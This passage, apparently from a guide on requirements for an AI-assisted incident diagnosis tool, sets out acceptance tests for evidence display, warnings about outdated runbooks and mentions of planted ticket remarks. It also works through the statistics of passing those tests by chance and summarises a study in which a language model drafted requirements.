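| When the tool makes a claim about telemetry, it displays the query behind the claim | Rerun the queries for 100 past claims on saved data. At least 95 must return the result the tool reported |
| When the tool cites a runbook for a different software version from the live one, it warns the operator | Plant 20 outdated runbooks. The tool must warn about all 20 |
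| When a remark in a ticket changes the diagnosis, the explanation mentions the remark | Collect 50 cases in which a planted remark changed the diagnosis. The explanation must mention it in at least 45 |

The tests for queries and runbooks check supporting evidence, and a tool built on a closed model can pass them. The test for planted remarks checks the model's explanation, and a team can run it without the model's weights. A pass would show only that the explanations mention this kind of influence, and the team would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

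Using more test cases also makes a flawed tool less likely to pass by chance. A tool that misses one outdated runbook in ten would still pass the runbook test, with its 20 planted runbooks, about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). With 45 planted runbooks, it would pass less than 1 percent of the time.

Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and checks them against the guideline. Six practitioners averaged 85 seconds per requirement with the tool and 111 seconds by hand. Eighteen developers rated the two sets about equally. The tasks came from reviews of consumer apps, so the study does not show how well the method works for infrastructure.

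Practitioners ranked correctness among the most important properties, but the guideline also leaves it out because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement meets a real need. For example, "The tool displays a confidence label within two seconds" is clear and easy to test, but a tool could meet this requirement with badly calibrated labels. Before writing the requirements, a team should therefore ask its operators which wrong recommendations they have accepted and what information would have led them to reject each one.
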